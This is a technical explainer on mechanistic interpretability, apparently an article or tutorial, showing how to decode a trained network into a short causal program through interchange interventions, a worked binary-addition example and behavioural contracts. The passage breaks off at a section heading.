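# Decoding a trained neural network into a short causal program

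## What it means to decode a network into a program

Decoding a trained neural network means writing a short, readable program that reaches its answers the way the network does. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it behaves well enough, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. The program proposed as an account of that procedure is called the surrogate program. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The usual comparison is with reverse engineering, where a programmer tries to recover source code from compiled machine code.

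A trained network, like machine code, can be inspected in full. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that in an obvious sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because every number inside it follows from other numbers by known arithmetic. That account is complete but almost useless to a human reader, who needs a coarser description that is still true of the network and has few enough variables to hold in mind.

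### Inside a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes with the input. The network computes each activation by multiplying the previous layer's activations by numbers called weights, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

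Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two positive numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger one, using three units in between:

```
u1 = ReLU(a - b)
u2 = ReLU(b - a)
u3 = ReLU(a + b)
output = (u1 + u2 + u3) / 2
```

For a = 3 and b = 5 the activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write it as two functions:

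h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)  and  y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the input at step i, h_i is the hidden state and y_i is the output. The function f receives the past only through h_{i−1}, so anything the network retains about earlier items has to be in that vector. This makes recurrent networks a convenient place to start, because we know where the algorithm's variables are, even though they may be hard to recognise.

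Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such single bottleneck. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text (roughly, each word or piece of a word), and every layer updates those vectors in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. Each attention head scores how well other positions match the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted average of what those positions hold. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately and adds its result to that position's vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equations to show that the vector after any layer equals the input vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because the vector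 is a sum of separate contributions, a researcher can sensibly ask what one head contributed.

### Three ways to reproduce a network

The claim that a program does what a network does can mean three things, which people often confuse. The program may give the right answers to the task, or it may give the network's answers, including its mistakes. It may also compute those answers in the same way, with intermediate variables that match the network's, and it is a causal account only in this third case.

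The three-unit network is enough to pull these apart. Here are three candidate programs for it:

```
larger(a, b):
    first = a > b
    return a if first else b

imitate(a, b):
    first = a > b
    if a + b < 0: return abs(a - b) / 2
    return a if first else b

sum_and_gap(a, b):
    total = max(0, a + b)
    gap = abs(a - b)
    return (total + gap) / 2
```

All three programs agree with the network on all positive numbers. For the inputs −3 and −5, which the network was not designed to handle, its activations are 2, 0 and 0, and it outputs 1. `larger` returns −3, which is the larger number but doesn't match the network's output. The other two programs return 1.

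Real networks have the same problem on inputs nobody thought to test. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found that some recurrent networks that classified strings with 100% accuracy on both training and test data had not learned the intended rule. Their method produced strings, absent from both sets, that the networks got wrong. A program written from the task description would have agreed with those networks on every test string and still misdescribed them. Such a program can also be written without examining a network. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, solved 30 of the 62 small tasks in the benchmark used by Michaud and colleagues from example inputs and outputs alone. A correct program is therefore weak evidence about what any particular network does.

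Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) count an input as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network received a training signal, and they require a match on at least 90% of inputs. Even a program with a perfect score may compute its answers differently from the network. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts.

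`imitate` and `sum_and_gap` are a pair of this kind. They return the same answer for every a and b, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. Observing the network's activations isn't enough either, because both programs have variables that can be read off the activations without error. `total` always equals u3, `gap` always equals u1 + u2, and the flag `first` is true exactly when u1 is above zero.

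### The causal requirement

To choose between candidate programs, a researcher has to intervene on the network. An intervention sets some activations to chosen values during a run and lets everything downstream compute as usual. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's information by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's state in one run (the base) with the same part from a run on another input (the source). Its advantage is that the network itself produces every inserted value.

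Suppose the base input is 3 and 5, and the source input is 9 and 4. On the source, u1 is 5 and u2 is 0. Copying those two activations into the base run, where u3 is still 8, makes the output (5 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 6.5.

In `imitate`, the same swap changes `first` from false to true, and the program returns 3. With 3 and 5 as inputs it has no way to return 6.5, whatever the flag. In `sum_and_gap` the swap changes `gap` from 2 to 5 while `total` stays at 8, and the program returns 6.5. So the network adds a total and a gap. It never selects one of its two inputs, although an observer could be forgiven for thinking so. (Geiger and colleagues themselves reduce this network to a comparison like the one in `larger` and describe the result as an abstraction of the network. By their own definition the swap counts against it.)

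The general requirement fits in one sentence: intervening on the network and then translating the result into the program's variables must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the program. In symbols, simplified from Geiger and colleagues:

τ(N[i]) = P[ω(i)]

N[i] is the full set of activations when the network runs under intervention i, and P[ω(i)] is the full set of program variables when the program runs under the translated intervention ω(i). The alignment map τ specifies which activations represent each variable. In the example, τ maps u3 to `total` and u1 + u2 to `gap`, and ω translates "set u1 to 5 and u2 to 0" into "set `gap` to 5".

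The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, but some have none. Setting u1 alone does not determine `gap`, so `sum_and_gap` does not predict the result. The result of a swap also depends on the map, so a swap can fail either because the program is false or because the researcher matched a true program to the wrong activations.

Exact equality is rare outside toy cases, so Geiger and colleagues also use a graded score, interchange accuracy. It is the share of interchange interventions for which the program correctly predicts the effect on the network. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score just compares the ordinary outputs of the program and the network. This is match accuracy, the least demanding case of the causal test.

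### Why the program must be short

Accuracy cannot be the only demand, because a lookup table meets it for any finite behaviour. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so a table with 81 rows gets every answer right but explains nothing. A program could instead check whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, and whether those two results are the same. With ten shapes, the table would need 10,000 rows, while the three comparisons would not change. The comparisons also predict the answer for untested shapes, which the table does not cover, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

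Causal accuracy does not solve this problem. A network copied line by line into code trivially passes every interchange test, since each activation is its own translation. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer of the kind they study can be translated exactly into a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLPs, provided that layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. However, the translated program grows exponentially with the depth of the network, and they do not regard it as interpretable. Most of their method consists of cutting it down. Weiss and colleagues found that extraction from some recurrent networks could produce automata with more than 30,000 states, and they set limits on time or size to stop it.

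Shorter programs are usually less accurate, so Huang and colleagues accept 90% accuracy rather than requiring a perfect match. An honest researcher decides how much accuracy to give up for brevity before seeing the program.

### The stages of the work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what its components do, and validating the descriptions. A finer division is more useful when the goal is a program.

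| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| State the behaviour | A network and a question about it | A behavioural contract: the inputs, outputs, error tolerance and program size by which to judge the result |
| Record the network | The inputs named in the contract | Activations and outputs for each run |
| Perturb it | The recordings and a list of places to intervene | A circuit: the subset of parts and connections that carries out the behaviour |
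| Find the variables | Activations inside the circuit | Coordinates (quantities computed from activations and claimed to be the algorithm's variables) and an alignment map |
| Estimate how they change | Coordinates and inputs, step by step | An operator: the rule that gives the next coordinates from the present ones and the input |
| Write the code | The operator, often as a table of values | The surrogate program |
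| Try to break it | Program, alignment map and network | Interchange accuracy, and any counterexamples |

The first stage settles questions that would otherwise be disputed later. For example, whether `larger` is an acceptable account of the three-unit network's behaviour depends on whether the contract includes negative numbers. Finding the variables tends to be harder than the toy example suggests. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shape-pairs task instead of setting its weights by hand, the weights did not show whether it used the three comparisons. The variables appeared only after a learned rotation of the hidden activations onto new axes. The main tool for the code-writing stage is symbolic regression, a search for the shortest formula that fits a set of input and output values.

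A counterexample is an input or an intervention on which the program and the network disagree. It appears at the end of the decoding process, but the error that caused it is often several stages earlier. Suppose two strings bring a recurrent network to the same values of the chosen coordinates, but adding the same ending to both makes the network accept one and reject the other. No operator on those coordinates can be right, because equal coordinates and equal inputs would have to lead to equal results. The coordinates lack closure, the property that they and the input suffice to predict the next coordinates. Fixing this requires going back to find the distinction that the coordinates miss.

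Weiss and colleagues built this check against the network into their algorithm. It keeps two descriptions of the network. One is a proposed automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The other is a rough division of the network's hidden states into regions. When the two descriptions disagree on a string, the algorithm runs the network on that string to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample used to revise it. If the division is too coarse, the algorithm splits one region in two and starts the comparison again.

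### Where the method comes from

Automaton extraction is the oldest source of this approach. In the 1990s Giles, Omlin and others recovered automata from small recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state. Weiss and colleagues observe that the original demonstration used networks with 8 hidden values. Two intervals per unit give 256 combinations for such a network, but more than 10³⁰ for a network with 100 units. Other researchers grouped the recorded hidden states into clusters instead. In both cases, researchers fixed the division before extraction began, and had to rerun the procedure with different settings and pick the best-looking result.

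Circuit analysis began with image networks, and researchers later applied it to language models. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. A circuit shows which parts of a network matter and how they connect, but it is not yet a program. Huang and colleagues point out that circuits are usually tied to particular input lengths and templates, so they do not directly give an algorithm that works at every length.

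Attempts to produce the program automatically are more recent. Michaud and colleagues translated recurrent networks into Python code in 2024, and Huang and colleagues translated small transformers into short programs in 2026. Huang and colleagues often succeeded with networks that generalised to inputs longer than those in training, but did not succeed with networks that failed on longer inputs. They take this to suggest that the failing networks rely on tangled mechanisms unlike any short program. They may well be right, but their translation depends on the linear stand-in for layer normalisation, which they report tends to hold in the networks that generalise, so some of the failures could come from the method rather than the networks.

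## The whole procedure on one small network: binary addition

To add two binary numbers by hand, you start with the lowest digits. You add the digits in each column, write 0 or 1 underneath, and carry a 1 into the next column if the total is 2 or more. A recurrent network can learn to do this if it receives one column per step, lowest digits first. Michaud and colleagues trained such networks and extracted a short program from one of them. The example is small enough to work through every stage by hand.

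The smallest network Michaud and colleagues found in their search carries two numbers from step to step. A layer of four ReLU units and a linear layer update those numbers, and a linear function computes the output digit from them. Over many runs, the pairs fall into four tight clusters, which the researchers interpret as two bits, the output digit just written (a) and the carry (b).

Those are real findings. The weights and coordinates below are inventions for illustration, and they give rounder numbers than training would. They define a hand-built adder with three ReLU units, in which c and d are the two input digits and x and y are the hidden state:

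```
s  = c + d + (1.1*y - 0.4*x + 0.34) / 1.63
u1 = ReLU(s)
u2 = ReLU(s - 1)
u3 = ReLU(s - 2)
x  =  0.3 + 1.1*u1 - 2.7*u2 + 2.7*u3
y  = -0.2 + 0.4*u1 + 0.5*u2 - 0.5*u3
output = (1.3*x + 0.5*y - 0.29) / 1.63
```

Every run starts at x = 0.3 and y = −0.2. The symbol s stands for a weighted sum that all three units share. Without the explanation, a reader would struggle to recognise addition in these weights, since neither x nor y is a carry.

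### The contract, the recording and a first perturbation

The behavioural contract for this example covers pairs of ten-digit binary strings, written lowest digit first. The program must return the correct digit for each of the ten columns, and it may use two variables, each updated by one line of code. The output has no eleventh digit to hold a carry from the tenth column, so the task is strictly addition modulo 1,024.

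The demand for no errors follows Michaud and colleagues, who discarded every task on which their networks fell short of 100% test accuracy and counted a program as a solution only if it got the task completely right. An adder copied from a textbook would pass, so everything after this point serves the causal claim. (GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples alone, did not manage to write one.)

Recording means running the network on many pairs and storing the inputs, the hidden state and the output at every step. A thousand random ten-digit pairs give 10,000 steps. This is the record for 3 plus 1, cut to four columns, with the lowest digits first:

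| Step | Inputs c, d | State after the step (x, y) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | (−0.2, 1.1) | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | (−0.2, 1.1) | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | (0.3, −0.2) | 0 |

The outputs 0, 0, 1, 0 are the number 4. Steps 3 and 4 have the same inputs but different outputs, so the difference must come from the hidden state.

The next stage is to find which parts of the network matter. Since there are only two hidden numbers, the obvious experiment is to ablate each in turn by replacing it with its average, which is 0.6 for x and 0.65 for y. Earlier steps affect the ReLU units only through the fraction in the first line of the code. Without ablation, that fraction is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't.

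Ablating y destroys this signal immediately. The fraction becomes 0.57 and 0.30 in the two states without a carry, and 0.70 and 0.43 in the two with one, so one state without a carry now has a higher value than one with a carry. Ablating x does less obvious damage. A carry of 1 becomes 0.80, and if each of the next few columns contains a single 1, it sinks to 0.68, then 0.61, then 0.57, losing about 39% of its remaining distance from 0.5 each time. Both x and y are therefore needed to maintain the carry, but a researcher who rounded the outputs and tested only short sums might conclude that x was dispensable.

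Other networks keep the carry in a single unit. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes an adder in which one unit adds the incoming carry to the two input digits, and another halves that total, rounds down and stores the result as the next carry. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks with 20 recurrent units to add in base 2 and base 4, injecting noise that pushed the units towards fully on or fully off. In the base-4 network they show, only one neuron feeds back into the recurrent layer. They infer that this neuron presumably codes the carry, since nothing else has to survive from one column to the next. Ablating single units would quickly locate the carry in either network, but it would give confusing results in the hand-built adder, which spreads the carry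 over both hidden numbers.

### Four clusters and what happens between them

Plotting the recorded states of the hand-built adder gives four points. A trained network would give four small clouds, and the points would be their centres. Before anyone knows what they mean, neutral names are safer:

K = (0.3, −0.2), L = (1.4, 0.2), M = (−0.2, 1.1), N = (0.9, 1.5)

These are the corners of a parallelogram, because opposite sides are the same displacement:

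L − K = (1.1, 0.4) = N − M

M − K = (−0.5, 1.3) = N − L

We would expect this arrangement if the state stores two separate bits, each by adding its own fixed displacement. Adding (−0.5, 1.3) then changes one bit from 0 to 1, whatever the value of the other. The two displacements don't have to be perpendicular or aligned with the x and y axes, and here they are neither.

With the clusters in hand, the researcher can tabulate the transitions. Each recorded step gives a starting cluster, a pair of inputs and a destination. There are 16 combinations of cluster and inputs, and in a thousand random runs even the rarest turns up about 220 times, so every entry has plenty of evidence behind it. The two inputs are interchangeable, which leaves three columns:

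| From | To, if both inputs are 0 | To, if one input is 1 | To, if both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K | L | M |
| L | K | L | M |
| M | L | M | N |
| N | L | M | N |

The rows for K and L are identical, and so are the rows for M and N, so the next state doesn't depend on which member of a pair the network was in. The two members differ only in their output, which is 0 in K and M and 1 in L and N. The only thing about the current state that affects later outputs is which pair it belongs to, and this is the carry.

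The table also shows why the update needs its ReLU units. From K, a column with a single 1 moves the state by (1.1, 0.4), to L. A purely linear update would move it twice as far for a column with two 1s, to (2.5, 0.6), where there is no cluster. The network goes to M. (This resolves a discrepancy in print. For binary addition, the preprint by Michaud and colleagues lists a linear update with a nonlinear read-out, and the journal version lists the reverse. Only the journal version is compatible with four clusters.)

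A bad division into clusters would show up at this stage. Suppose the researcher had looked only at the output digit and merged K with M and L with N. From the merged cluster K–M, inputs of 0 and 0 would sometimes lead to an output of 0 (from K) and sometimes 1 (from M). This inconsistency in the transition table shows a failure of closure, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls a non-determinism conflict.

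Using too many clusters does less harm. In base 4, an output digit and a carry make 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, but Oliva and Lago-Fernández found 14 clusters in their base-4 network. Its transitions were still deterministic, so the extra clusters are presumably duplicates that behave alike. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found such duplicates in a string-classifying network, where a standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced eight clusters to five.

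### Naming the bits and writing the program

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 10, 01 and 11 to the four clusters, but only 8 fit the parallelogram. Any of the four corners can be 00 and either of its two neighbours can be 10, and these choices fix the other two labels. In each of the remaining 16 labellings, one of the bits records whether the output digit and the carry differ, which is a valid but awkward variable.

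Michaud and colleagues do not rely on the shape, because they found that clusters representing bits sometimes form a parallelogram and sometimes look more random. Their program tries all 24 labellings, writes code for each and keeps the shortest. (If the hidden state stores integers, the points form a lattice, and a separate lattice finder recovers its axes.)

The labelling that wins is K = 00, L = 10, M = 01 and N = 11, writing the output digit a first and the carry b second. The whole transition table then depends on one sum:

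| b + c + d | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The new a is 1 when the sum is odd, which programmers write as b xor c xor d. The new b is 1 when the sum is at least 2. With ^ for xor, the surrogate program is:

```
add(first_string, second_string):
    a = 0
    b = 0
    for each column, with digits c and d:
        new_a = b ^ c ^ d
        new_b = (b + c + d > 1)
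        a = new_a
        b = new_b
        output a
```

Hardware designers call this a ripple-carry adder. The old value of `a` does not appear on the right-hand side, which corresponds to the identical rows in the transition table.

Changing this labelling can make the program longer. If we reverse the carry bit, it is 1 when there is no carry. A reversed bit of 1 with inputs 1 and 0 gives a sum of 2 and stays at 1. A reversed bit of 0 with inputs 1 and 1 also gives a sum of 2, but stays at 0. The new carry bit is therefore no longer a function of the sum, and the search by Michaud and colleagues can no longer use its shortcut. Reversing a instead adds a correction to the output line. Exchanging the names a and b leaves the program otherwise unchanged, so two labellings tie for the shortest program.

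The margin isn't large. A search that allowed comparisons between variables could write the reversed carry rule as c + d <= b, which is slightly shorter than b + c + d > 1, although the rule for a would then need an extra "not". All 24 labellings describe the same four-state machine, so no experiment that moves the network from one cluster to another could distinguish between them. Choosing the shortest program selects the version that is easiest to read in a given notation.

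Binary addition is also an easy case for the method. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with equally small hidden states that learned to add in every base from 3 to 7, but the same pipeline failed to produce a correct program for any of them.

### Swapping the state

The program fits the recorded behaviour, so the next step is to change b during a run and see whether the program still predicts the outputs.

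The base run is 3 plus 1, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0. After step 2 its state is M, or (−0.2, 1.1), meaning a = 0 and b = 1. The source run is 0 plus 0, whose state after step 2 is K, or (0.3, −0.2), meaning a = 0 and b = 0. The interchange intervention replaces M with K in the base run, which then continues with its own remaining inputs, all 0.

In the program the swap sets b to 0, so the third output is 0 xor 0 xor 0 = 0, where it used to be 1. The hand-built network does the same. Without the swap, the first line of its code at step 3 gives

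s = 0 + 0 + (1.1 × 1.1 − 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.34) / 1.63 = 1.63 / 1.63 = 1

and the state moves to L, with an output of 1. With the swap it gives

s = 0 + 0 + (1.1 × (−0.2) − 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.34) / 1.63 = 0 / 1.63 = 0

and the state stays at K, with an output of 0.

One weakness of this test is that the altered run ends up with the source run's outputs, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the swap may simply have turned one run into the other. A better base run is 7 plus 1, which outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. The same swap after step 2 removes the carry, but the third column still contains a 1, so the program predicts 0, 0, 1, 0, which neither original run outputs. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) builds its test pairs on this principle. It makes the base by overwriting some positions of a target sequence with random symbols, and the source by overwriting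 the other positions. The network can reproduce the target only if the swap combines the right part of each.

The program also predicts that some swaps will leave later digits unchanged. In the run for 3 plus 3, the state after step 2 is N, with a = 1 and b = 1. Copying N over M in the run for 3 plus 1 changes the output digit a but not the carry b. The second output becomes 1 if the researcher reads it after the swap, and the third and fourth outputs stay at 1 and 0. A network that used the old output digit to compute later digits would fail this test, even if it passed the test on the carry.

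*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) reports the same kind of experiment on a simple recurrent network trained on sequences of letters. Setting the network's state to the centre of a cluster from a different context made it predict L as the next letter instead of E.

### A rival that passes most tests

A second program for the same network finds the carry into a column by going back to the input strings and adding only the eight columns just before it, assuming that nothing was carried into the first of them. The carry is always right for the first nine columns, since none has more than eight before it. In the tenth it can be wrong, because the program ignores column 1.

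It errs only when column 1 creates a carry and columns 2 to 9 all pass it along. Column 1 creates a carry when both digits are 1, which has probability 1/4 for random strings. A column passes a carry along without creating or absorbing one when exactly one of its digits is 1, which has probability 1/2. So the error rate is

1/4 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024

The rival's match accuracy is therefore 99.9%. The chance that 200 random tests all miss the error is

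(1 − 1/1,024)²⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.195) ≈ 0.82

and a researcher would need about 3,070 random tests for a 95% chance of catching it. The batch of 65,536 samples on which Michaud and colleagues tested their networks would contain about 64 errors if the pairs were random, so it would expose this rival easily. But the advantage doesn't last. A rival that looks back 16 columns, tested on strings of length 18, errs once in 2¹⁸ pairs, and a batch of 65,536 would miss it 78% of the time.

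Someone who has read the rival's code can do better with a single test. The strings 1111111110 and 1000000000, lowest digit first, are the numbers 511 and 1:

| Column | 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second string | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True carry into the column | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival's carry into column 10 | | | 0 |
| Correct output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival's output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

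The network and the ripple-carry program output 0000000001, which is 512. The rival outputs ten zeros. To compute column 10, it reads columns 2 to 9, starting with no carry. Each of those columns contains a single 1, so it ends with no carry.

The interchange intervention exposes the rival's error on much shorter numbers. Replacing the state from 3 plus 1 with the state from 0 plus 0 after step 2 leaves the input strings unchanged. The rival computes the carry from those strings, which have 1 and 1 in the first column and 1 and 0 in the second, so it predicts a carry into the third column and an output of 1. The network outputs 0. In random pairs, the base and source carries differ about half the time after the first few columns, and the rival gets the next digit wrong whenever they do. Its interchange accuracy on that digit is close to 50%, compared with a match accuracy of 99.9%.

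However, a recurrent network cannot go back to its inputs, so its architecture ruled out this version of the rival explanation before the experiment began. The swap is more informative for architectures that can look back. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) swaps the whole hidden state to test whether it contains everything the network needs. If it does, the network's behaviour changes to match the new state. If the network also draws on other positions, its behaviour at positions the swap didn't touch stays the same.

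A defender of the rival could also move the eight-column memory into the hidden state. Because the program drops a carry after eight columns, it would then have to track the carry's age. This requires nine conditions, one for no carry and eight for a carry that arose one to eight columns ago. When the output digit is 0, the hand-built network has the same state, M, for a new carry and an eight-column-old one, so exchanging them cannot affect anything that follows. The revised rival predicts that the exchange will change the digits as soon as one more column has passed the carry along.

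A trained network might encode the age of a carry in small differences between states within a cluster, which the hand-built example doesn't have. Oliva and Lago-Fernández placed their networks at cluster centres, added random noise to the state and measured its distance from the centres over the next five steps. The distance fell almost to zero within a few steps, both in the base-4 adder and in a network trained on a string-classification task. Differences that vanish this quickly are unlikely to carry information across eight columns.

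These tests matter more if the rival's window is one column longer. A program that looks back nine columns correctly adds all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit strings, because the tenth column has only nine before it. It meets the behavioural contract except for the size limit. It would also satisfy the specification that Michaud and colleagues formally verified, which covers ten-digit strings. Only longer strings or interventions on the state can distinguish it from true addition.

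Language models do something like this, with a much shorter window. They write the highest digit first, so they need each carry before they have written the columns it comes from. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that they look only one column ahead. If the digits there add up to 10 or more, the model predicts a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, it predicts none. At 9, the carry depends on lower columns, so the model can only guess. In one of the paper's examples, 147 plus 255, the middle digits add up to 9, and a model begins the answer with 3 although the sum is 402.

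Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% and 94.6% they measured for the models Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B without a worked example in the prompt. They treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, with a probability of 1 in 10, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to about 95%. That is close to Mistral's accuracy and suggests that Gemma does somewhat better than guessing. The researchers' tests on five sets of 100 sums give stronger evidence. Each set covers one way a carry can or cannot reach the first digit, and both models struggled on the two sets in which the middle digits add up to 9.

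Larger models may fail differently. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Many of the wrong answers, and most of Claude's, came from borderline columns, where the model carried a 1 when the total was 9 or failed to carry when it was 10. These errors look largely independent of one another. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program with a fixed window would instead fail on every carry chain longer than the window and on nothing else. A surrogate program for these models would therefore need a random element, which neither the ripple-carry adder nor its rival has.

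## Deciding what the program must reproduce, and recording it

In the binary-addition example, a program that looked back nine columns gave the correct answer for every pair of ten-digit strings, and only the size limit in the behavioural contract excluded it. The wording of a contract determines which wrong programs pass. It's best to settle it before recording anything, because a researcher who already has a favourite program will tend to excuse its mistakes.

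### The clauses of a contract

A contract starts with the inputs and how often each kind appears. The frequencies matter because match accuracy is an average weighted by them, so a program can fail on every input of a rare kind and still score well.

The next clause specifies the output to match. For a language model, the usual choices are the top answer, the full set of probabilities, or the difference between the scores of two competing answers. Suppose a model scores "Mary" at 4.0 and "John" at 3.0 as the next word, and removing one attention head changes the scores to 3.1 and 3.0. The top answer is still "Mary", so the removal seems to have no effect, but the difference between the scores has dropped from 1.0 to 0.1. However, this difference doesn't reflect the scores of other words. If the removal also raised "the" to 5.0, the model would no longer answer with a name, and the difference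 would still be 0.1. Matching the full probabilities would capture that change, but the program would then have to reproduce the network's uncertainty about thousands of irrelevant words, and it would rarely stay short.

The contract must also specify whether the program should reproduce the network or the ideal task, because the two differ wherever the network makes mistakes. *Failure by Interference* examines language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters that make errors when balancing brackets. Some of their components reliably promote the correct bracket, others promote wrong ones, and errors occur when the faulty components outweigh the reliable ones. A program that gave only correct answers would leave out the faulty components.

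The tolerance clause should state a number and the groups of inputs to which it applies. Huang and colleagues accepted a 90% match for transformers, but there is less reason to accept mismatches when the network is small and never errs. The size limit should use units that two people would count the same way, such as variables, lines and constants. It should also count table entries, because otherwise a whole lookup table could count as one line. The contract also lists the regimes held back for testing, such as longer inputs, which the researcher does not use until the program is final.

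A contract should not prescribe the mechanism. Textbook programs match brackets with a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers trained to handle bracket strings almost perfectly do not typically show stack-like attention patterns. A contract that required a stack would have ruled out the correct description of how many of these transformers work.

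### A complete contract and a weak one

Imagine a recurrent network that reads a string of 20 round brackets and outputs a score, which is above zero if it classifies the string as balanced. A balanced string passes two tests. It has as many opening as closing brackets, and no bracket closes before one has opened for it. The string `)(` passes the first test and fails the second. The two tests divide the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings into four groups:

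| Group | Equal counts | Never closes early | Strings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | 16,796 | 1.6% |
| Wrong order | yes | no | 167,960 | 16.0% |
| Left open | no | yes | 167,960 | 16.0% |
| Both faults | no | no | 695,860 | 66.4% |

Here is a complete contract for this network, beside a weak one that might look reasonable at first:

| Clause | Complete contract | Weak contract |
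|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Strings of 20 brackets, a quarter from each group | Strings of 20 brackets, half balanced and half random unbalanced ones |
| Output | "Balanced" if the network's score is above zero, otherwise "unbalanced" | "Balanced" or "unbalanced" |
| Reference | The trained network, mistakes included | The correct answer |
| Tolerance | At least 99% agreement within every group | At least 90% correct overall |
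| Program size | Two variables, one line of code to update each, no lookup tables | No limit |
| Held back | Strings of 22 to 40 brackets from the same four groups, with the same reference and tolerance | Nothing |

This program passes the weak contract:

```
count_only(string):
    depth = 0
    for each bracket in string:
        if bracket == "(": depth = depth + 1
        else: depth = depth - 1
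    return depth == 0
```

It never checks the order, so it accepts `)(`. On the weak contract's inputs it gets the balanced half right. It errs on 167,960 of the 1,031,780 unbalanced strings, or 16.3% of the other half, which makes its overall accuracy 91.9%. (With uniformly random strings, a program that always answered "unbalanced" would score 98.4%.)

If the network has learned the task, the complete contract rejects `count_only`, because the program and the network disagree on every string in the wrong-order group. But the network may have learned only to count, in which case `count_only` is the right program and the complete contract accepts it. The weak contract would give a perfect score to a program that applied both tests, although that program would misdescribe this network.

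### Averages and templates

The 91.9% figure doesn't show that `count_only` is always wrong on one group. Comparing average performance instead of answers on each input can miss even more. If a network and a program are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the questions despite having identical accuracy.

The same problem affects causal scrubbing. This test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tried the test on artificial examples where the right answer was known. Some false hypotheses passed because the replacements improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. A commenter on the paper suggests scoring the worst experiment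 instead, but concedes that this probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Setting a tolerance for each group, as in the complete contract, is a compromise between using the average and using the worst experiment.

Language models bring a further difficulty because researchers often test them on sentences built from a template, and a program can pass by relying on the template's word positions. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Causal scrubbing* describes the well-known circuit for this task as explaining low error "as measured on a synthetic distribution". If the answer always came first, a program that returned the first name would pass. Swapping the first two names in half the sentences would make that program fail, but a program could still pass by comparing the second and fourth words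 with the ninth and returning the one that doesn't recur. Adding a word at the start would make this second program fail too. The contract therefore needs several templates, with at least one held back.

### Recording for the later stages

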